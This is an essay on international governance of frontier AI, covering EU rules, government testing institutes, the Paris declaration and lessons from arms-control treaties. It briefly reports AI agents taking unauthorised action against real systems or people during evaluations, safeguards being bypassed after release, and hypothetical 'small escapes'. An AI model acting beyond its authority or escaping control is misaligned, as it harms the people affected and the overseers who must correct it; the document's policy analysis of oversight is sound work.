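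Evidence that the rules changed testing is weaker. OpenAI announced its first training pause after the Hugging Face attack, six days before the AI Office sent any requests. In November OpenAI hired four outside assessors. EU law might explain this, because it requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts, but OpenAI linked the contracts to the White House Accord. Both explanations fit the dates. An email or board paper that mentioned the AI Act would help to decide between them, as would a difference between the tests for models sold in Europe and elsewhere.

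Another dispute is whether European rules spread to other countries. Many companies that rebuilt their data systems for EU privacy law had little reason to keep a second, looser system for everyone else. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documentation. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, apply to the model itself. Signatories would then follow the code everywhere, because making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Each argument can be right about different duties. For example, users in Kenya would probably benefit from a requirement to train a model to refuse certain requests, but not from a requirement to send Brussels a risk assessment.

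### What twenty jurisdictions have on paper

Few other places have tried anything similar. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain acts or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded confirmed absences of these provisions as carefully as the provisions themselves.

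Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five of those had more than one provision in each. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

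Most existing duties fall on the companies that use AI. A bank might have to tell its supervisor that an AI system had failed, while the foreign company that built the model would not have to tell anyone. Prohibitions target what people do with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do. A prohibition on misuse can punish someone who uses a model to hack a hospital, but keeping a model with that ability off the market requires a prohibition on the ability itself.

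The study also found that the incident reporting rules had no way to add up related incidents that were each too small to report, and did not require developers to report near misses. A regulator could therefore hear nothing about ten small escapes that together pointed to a dangerous fault. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close such gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to forbid. Requiring developers to report near misses would be an easy first step.

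These figures come from a working paper whose data end on 30 July 2026, three days before the EU's new powers took effect. The figures cover what governments have written, including proposals that may never become law. Most of the texts don't bind developers, so they are unlikely to have changed how developers test their models. In the sample, only the EU has a regulator that can compel a developer to have its model evaluated.

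### Public testing

Governments can also learn what a model does by testing it themselves. The best-known institution for this is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and depends on developers to give it access. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for stronger safeguards on 30 November 2026, he still had to ask the companies to be transparent and offer them the institute's help, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Usually, the company gets expert testing under a government's name, and the government sees the model before the public does.

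An institute with voluntary access has to stay useful to the companies it examines, because a company that disliked a finding could give the testers less time or fewer tools for its next model. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its results. By contrast, the EU's AI Office can demand an evaluation, but the signatories of the open letter think it still needs the capacity to check developers' claims. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the EU could combine it with its own legal powers.

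There is some evidence that government testers change models. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses in their safeguards that British and American government testers had found and the companies had then fixed. The fixes were real, though both the companies and the institutes had an interest in advertising them. No finding by AISI is publicly known to have stopped or postponed a release. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but Amodei did not attribute the delay to a government institute.

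Testing also misses weaknesses. AISI helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release in June 2026, but within days Amazon reported a way around them. Tests can also be dangerous. In July AISI disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A country that wants its own institute therefore has to pay for secure test facilities as well as good researchers.

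AISI's clearest influence is on its own government. Its directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will work for much more capable systems. They also said they remained highly uncertain. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for an international agreement.

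The timing suggests that the letter influenced the announcement less than it seems to have. Burnham had talked about a global AI agreement in September and had promised on 9 November to put AI high on the agenda of the G20, a group of large economies. A new cabinet committee also usually takes more than a day to arrange. Byrne notes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that a parliamentary report had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier, though Byrne was one of the MPs behind that report. A cyberattack had also just shut down services at the work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said AI had probably assisted it. The letter may have made the announcement more forceful, but Burnham would almost certainly have proposed some agreement without it.

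Institutes in several countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If they used the same methods, a small country could rely on another member's results instead of repeating the tests. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports more such exchange but says countries may supervise models differently. The network has no power over developers, and there is no public evidence that its work has changed a model release.

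Comparable results could also encourage risk-taking, since teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Institutes can reduce this danger by publishing how well an AI model's safeguards work and keeping detailed measurements of its abilities confidential.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. In Seoul the following May, leading AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop a model whose risks they could not control.

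The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, showed how fragile the agreement was. China was among 61 countries that signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against regulation that would stop developers from taking risks. India hosted the fourth summit, called the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi in February 2026. That same month Anthropic, which had joined the Seoul commitments, dropped its own promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

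The summits produced testing institutes, which Britain and other countries set up around the time of the first two. The institutes have continued after several of the politicians who founded them left office.

### The September call

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* came from outside the summit series, during the UN General Assembly. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which fits on one page and makes three demands:

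- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

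The signatories noted warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks. They proposed testing, information and institutions as remedies, but did not ask anyone to slow down. They did not say what the thresholds should be. They addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies rather than lawmakers, so they did not say who would make it mandatory.

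On 21 September the Finnish list had 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Two of the names were Finnish, and one was the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) also counts 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The text stayed open to new endorsements, so any count should be given with its date.

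Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent on 22 September. On 9 November, France hosted and signed a declaration that cites the call as part of its groundwork. Signing it supports the call's aims but is not the same as endorsing its text.

Some signatories had relevant powers. The Netherlands licenses the machines that make advanced chips, and the Commission can keep a model off the European market. The call did not commit either to use those powers, and there is no evidence that it influenced the White House Accord or the US-China dialogue announced later that month.

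### The Paris declaration

Companies and governments signed the same text at the November meeting in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's official copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments at signing: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, as did four civil society organisations.

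The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of their countries is on the official list of signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian copy does not support this. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

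The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, to build ways of interrupting them and to strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to improve early warnings of serious incidents. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

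For a company that sells its best models in Europe, much of this repeats the law.

| Subject | EU AI Act | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Required for the most capable models | Requested of all frontier developers | Promised by the developers that signed |
| Serious incidents | Developers must report them to the AI Office | Governments should share reports | Signatories will improve alerts and notification |
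| Penalty | Fines and loss of market access | None | None |
| Limit on the pace of development | None | None | None |

The public repository is the most useful addition, because a government that cannot afford its own institute could read the results there. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. By early December the declaration was less than a month old, too recent to judge its effect fairly. The obvious indicator is whether OpenAI and Anthropic publish the evaluations of their next models in the promised format and in more detail than in their earlier reports. If Google, which did not sign, published the same information at the same time, commercial habit would be as good an explanation as the declaration.

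### British plans and a Canadian board

Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed a statement on AI. AISI and its counterpart AI Norway are to share methods for testing and security, and the two governments will explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and defence. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations. It could still lead to useful exchanges between the two institutes, and these need little legal work and no approval from Washington or Beijing.

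Britain's larger plan is a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit it will host in November 2027. Burnham wants agreement on four principles: humans can detect when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI benefits the public. AISI is to propose international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 includes the United States and China, which the September call and the Paris declaration lack. But either country can refuse to sign, and Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen less than two weeks before Burnham spoke.

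IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham says the world cannot wait that long. Anthropic intends to start training its next model in January, ten months before the summit.

Canada wants a permanent "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Shenzhen that he had discussed a framework for AI with Xi Jinping, and that it should aim at least for monitoring and shared lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. On 3 December his AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the board urgent but would not say whether it would be created, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports.

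On 1 December, EU ministers also called for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The Commission hopes Washington will be more receptive now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress, but von der Leyen expects progress to take time.

### Whether declarations delay the law

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the Paris text. He expects it to fail because it has "no teeth" and no regulators to follow it up. A company can sign it and carry on as before, and a government can point to its signature when parliament asks why there is no law.

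Britain gives this criticism some support. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks last until the Manchester summit, this could delay the law by a year or more. Diplomacy may not be the cause of the delay, though, because a government that disliked regulation could have found another reason to wait. The EU has pursued diplomacy and regulation at the same time. Von der Leyen signed the September call while the AI Office was waiting for developers to answer its questions.

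Defenders reply that declarations prepare institutions for when governments are ready to act. Schwab and colleagues describe one version of this as "convergence through practice", in which voluntary promises gradually become shared tests, common standards and finally conditions that customers insist on. They also cite Chatham House's view that serious global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist. The testing institutes are the best example of such institutions so far. A working repository or an agreed incident form would also give governments something to build on, but another statement of principles would add little.

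Declarations might also make the leading powers take loss of control more seriously, which would encourage restraint in a trust dilemma. Evidence of this would be signs that American or Chinese officials saw the danger as greater after reading or discussing a declaration. Carney's conversation with Xi could have had that effect, but neither side has published anything that shows it. The summer's hacking incidents are a far more likely cause of any new concern, and the signatories of the September call cited them as a reason for their own concern.

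A government can make the next declaration it signs more effective by pairing it with a measure it controls. It could introduce a bill that makes outside testing compulsory, or buy AI only from developers whose results are in the Paris repository. Either step would give companies a reason to comply even if no other country signed.

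## What smaller states achieved with earlier weapons and with military AI

Diplomacy on frontier AI is too recent to show whether smaller countries can start an agreement that great powers respect, or how long one would last. Campaigns against nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions have longer records, and governments are already applying some of the same methods to military AI.

### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

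In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. That October, while Americans worried about a missile gap, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to look for ways to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. American allies disliked his draft because the United States was stationing nuclear weapons in Europe. Aiken put only one paragraph to a vote, the one recognising the danger of nuclear weapons spreading. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, and he withdrew the rest.

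He proposed a new text each year. In 1959 the United States voted in favour and the Soviet Union abstained, and in 1960 they swapped positions. The 1961 resolution passed unanimously. It called on nuclear-armed states not to give up control of their weapons or share the information needed to make them, and on other states not to make or acquire any. The word "control" made agreement possible, because American weapons could stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them.

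A treaty took almost seven more years. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and neither superpower wanted West Germany to have one. After Washington dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet shared with its NATO allies, the two superpowers submitted identical drafts in 1967. The first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 closely follow Aiken's bargain, and Ireland was the first country to sign. The superpowers wanted a treaty because it served their own interests, but Ireland's patient redrafting helps to explain its form and perhaps made it happen sooner.

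In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but South Africa dismantled its arsenal and joined in 1991. The treaty helped limit the spread, but so did the United States, which protected its allies and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear programmes.

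The NPT did not end the race between the superpowers. Its members promised to negotiate an end to the arms race but set no deadline, and the world's nuclear stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in 1986. The treaty is still in force and nearly every country belongs to it, but members still disagree over disarmament. According to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), the treaty's latest review conference ended in May without consensus. The previous two had also failed to reach consensus.

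### The landmine ban

Anti-personnel mines explode when somebody steps on or near them, often years after a war. In May 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on particularly harmful weapons, agreed on new limits on these mines but not a ban. Members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

Canada started separate negotiations to ban anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a meeting of governments that favoured a ban and surprised them by inviting them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria drafted the text, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines supplied evidence about victims and put pressure on governments at home. At the final negotiations, in Oslo, decisions could pass by a two-thirds vote, so no country had a veto. When the United States asked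 for an exception for Korea, the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States, Russia or China.

Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of countries that produce them has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. The *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's yearly survey, recorded about 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. Clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed to the fall. In 2024 the count was back above 6,000, and Myanmar and Syria had the most casualties.

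The first withdrawals followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Ukraine is still a member because a country cannot leave the treaty in the middle of a war, but in 2025 it announced a "suspension", which the treaty does not provide for.

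More than 160 countries remain in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The ban has therefore lasted in most of the world and failed mainly where members feared attack by a neighbour that had not joined.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act like landmines. Israel used large numbers in Lebanon in 2006. When the CCW's members failed that November to agree on negotiations for a ban, Norway copied Canada's method and gathered willing governments in Oslo in February 2007. In May 2008, 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin. The text let members fight alongside allies that still used the weapon, which made it easier for NATO countries to join, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

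By the end of 2023, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, nearly 1.5 million munitions holding about 179 million small bombs. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined the treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave, citing the Russian threat. More than 110 countries are still members.

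### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

Austria, Mexico, Ireland, Brazil and South Africa helped lead the campaign for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and every nuclear-armed state boycotted the talks. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, none of which has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

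Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, and campaigners credit the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with part of that change. But no country is known to have dismantled a warhead because of the treaty, and nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. Most of the treaty's members had already agreed under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining required little of them and changed little. Nine years is short by the standard of the NPT, but no nuclear-armed state has yet shown any sign of wanting to join.

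### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), about 2,000 delegates came, and the participants agreed on a "call to action" and a global commission to define responsible use.

The Dutch announcement gave no number of endorsements, and later counts differ. A month after the summit, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, counted 57 states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters article in the South China Morning Post, gives "more than 60". The lower count is the later one, so late signatures can't explain the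 difference.

| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57, or more than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

The Seoul figure comes from the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that Russia could not sign in Seoul because the hosts had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine.

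In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña, Spain, signed the joint declaration, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The number had reached 40 by the end of the month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 in July. That is still well below Seoul's total, but the signatories include three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan.

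The 2026 text was more specific than the earlier ones. Its 20 principles covered human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing, training, and the sharing of information about governments' oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe.

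RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, finds that the text still included only two of the five core recommendations from the summits' own commission. The text left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help countries build their skills. The summit also ended without a plan for another.

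American policy seems to have changed more than the summits did. Before the A Coruña meeting, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* noted that the United States would not drive the discussions as it had before. In December 2025, the United States had already voted against a UN resolution on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, that did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Because the United States rejected informal talks, it would probably have rejected a weaker Spanish text too.

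China's position is less clear. It neither opposed the December resolution nor abstained on it, and in 2023 it recommended working through the UN. It may object more to the Dutch and Korean summits than to rules on military AI.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments at the 2026 summit as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted restrictions but not tighter ones than their adversaries accepted. In that situation, reassurance alone isn't enough, and the REAIM texts provide for neither inspections nor penalties. The texts' clearest result is the UN process, and there is no public evidence that they have led any country to cancel or delay a military AI system.

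### UN votes on autonomous weapons

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know which target it will hit, when, or where. Existing laws of war apply to such weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

Most countries want new rules. The General Assembly's disarmament committee, to which every UN member belongs, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of the last four years. The first passed in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports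 161 votes in favour in 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), 156 in 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 163 in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

These small changes don't show a trend. The full Assembly votes some weeks after the committee, and in 2024 five countries that had not voted in favour in committee did so in the Assembly, raising the total from 161 to 166, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The full Assembly's 2025 vote was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

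Countries divided differently over a resolution calling for humans to keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The General Assembly passed it in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS notes that every other nuclear-armed state abstained, which includes China. Biden and Xi had agreed on much the same principle in 2024. The United States had since changed presidents, but Xi still led China, which suggests that nuclear powers may accept a limit in talks with each other and still refuse it from the General Assembly.

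### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW, the convention that Canada and Norway bypassed. In September 2026 an expert group with a Dutch chair agreed on a text that defines these weapons. Reports of the agreement, including Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), say 128 countries backed it. That is the convention's entire membership, and it decides by consensus, so the figure shows only that no country blocked the text. The group left open whether the eventual rules would be binding.

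The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed regulation and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

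The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Countries have discussed regulating autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

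The seven countries could leave the CCW and write a treaty with other willing governments, as Canada and Norway did. They would probably get stronger rules sooner, but without the United States or Russia. Staying would keep the main military powers in the negotiations but give each of them a veto. A sensible plan would be to draft a separate treaty now and set a date in 2028 for taking it elsewhere if the experts cannot agree. That date would put pressure on governments, as Canada's deadline did in 1997.

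### What the successes have in common

Three conditions help explain the different results. The great powers either shared an interest in the agreement or could stay out without ruining it, other countries could check whether members complied, and the weapon had little military value for those who gave it up.

A ban on blinding lasers, which Sweden and the Red Cross promoted, met the first and last of these. In 1995, CCW members agreed to forbid lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the ban. It was narrow, leaving armies free to use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs, and few generals thought they needed blinding weapons.

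| Agreement | Great powers' interest | Ease of checking | Military value of what members gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong | Fairly high, because bombs need rare materials and large plants | High, but the great powers kept their own weapons |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Weak | High for declared stockpiles, lower for hidden ones | Low for most members, high for some near Russia |
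| Nuclear ban treaty | Opposed | Untested on a nuclear-armed member | Almost none for current members |
| Autonomous weapons | Opposed by some | Low, because software can make the difference | High |

There are too few cases to prove that these conditions decide the outcome. The NPT succeeded with a weapon of enormous military value because it required the great powers to give up very little. The landmine ban changed its members' arsenals without great-power support. A halt to superintelligence would require a great power to give up its own weapons of high military value at the request of smaller states, which did not happen in any case in the table.

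### How frontier AI compares

The United States and China both want to keep dangerous AI models away from terrorists. An agreement to protect models from theft or limit their spread would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Smaller states could promote one as Ireland did, by proposing a wording each year and removing whatever either superpower could not accept. Such an agreement might prevent attacks, but it would leave the two leaders free to race and could make their lead a permanent privilege. An agreement to slow the leaders themselves would require both to believe that losing control of AI threatened them more than losing the race.

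Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. An inspector can measure enriched uranium but can't tell by looking at a data centre what its chips are computing, and a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied. Even nuclear inspections have missed a great deal. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites.

Frontier AI is also far more valuable than landmines. Armies had other ways to defend a border, and few civilian businesses needed mines, whereas giving up frontier models would hurt a country's economy as well as its defences. Finland and Lithuania left the landmine treaty once they feared Russia more, and members of an AI moratorium could also leave if a hostile neighbour had better models.

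Treaty negotiations are also slow compared with AI development. Ireland took ten years to get from its first proposal to a treaty. Canada took only 14 months, but mines changed little in that time, while AI developers release better models every few months. A treaty that names today's models or training methods could be obsolete before it takes effect.

Landmine campaigners also had doctors who had treated mine victims, and photographs of the victims. Nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe that an AI moratorium is meant to prevent. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 gave diplomats real examples to cite, but they were closer to a warning than to the injuries that moved governments to act in 1997.

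### Whether a norm binds countries outside a treaty

Supporters of these treaties reply that a ban can change behaviour even in countries that refuse to sign it. Once most of the world regards a weapon as shameful, they argue, governments lose support and companies lose customers if they use or sell it.

American policy on landmines partly supports this. Although the United States never joined the treaty, it stopped producing anti-personnel mines in 1997 and barely used any for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty can't explain all of this, since Congress had banned exports of the mines in 1992, five years before anyone signed. Public pressure and American forces' access to other weapons may explain more. The restraint also had a limit, as the United States agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

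Cluster munitions are a similar case. Textron, the last American company making them, announced in 2016 that it would stop. It cited falling orders and the political climate, so the stigma was probably one cause among several. Seven years later the American government sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its old stocks. In both cases the norm seems to have made a weapon less attractive in peacetime without preventing its use or transfer once a war made it valuable.

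A norm could influence AI companies more than it influenced armies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to banks and ministries in countries that want outside testing, and those customers could refuse a model that no independent expert had examined. This would work even if the United States and China signed nothing. But it depends on customers knowing what a company has done, and it would not affect models that a developer uses only internally.
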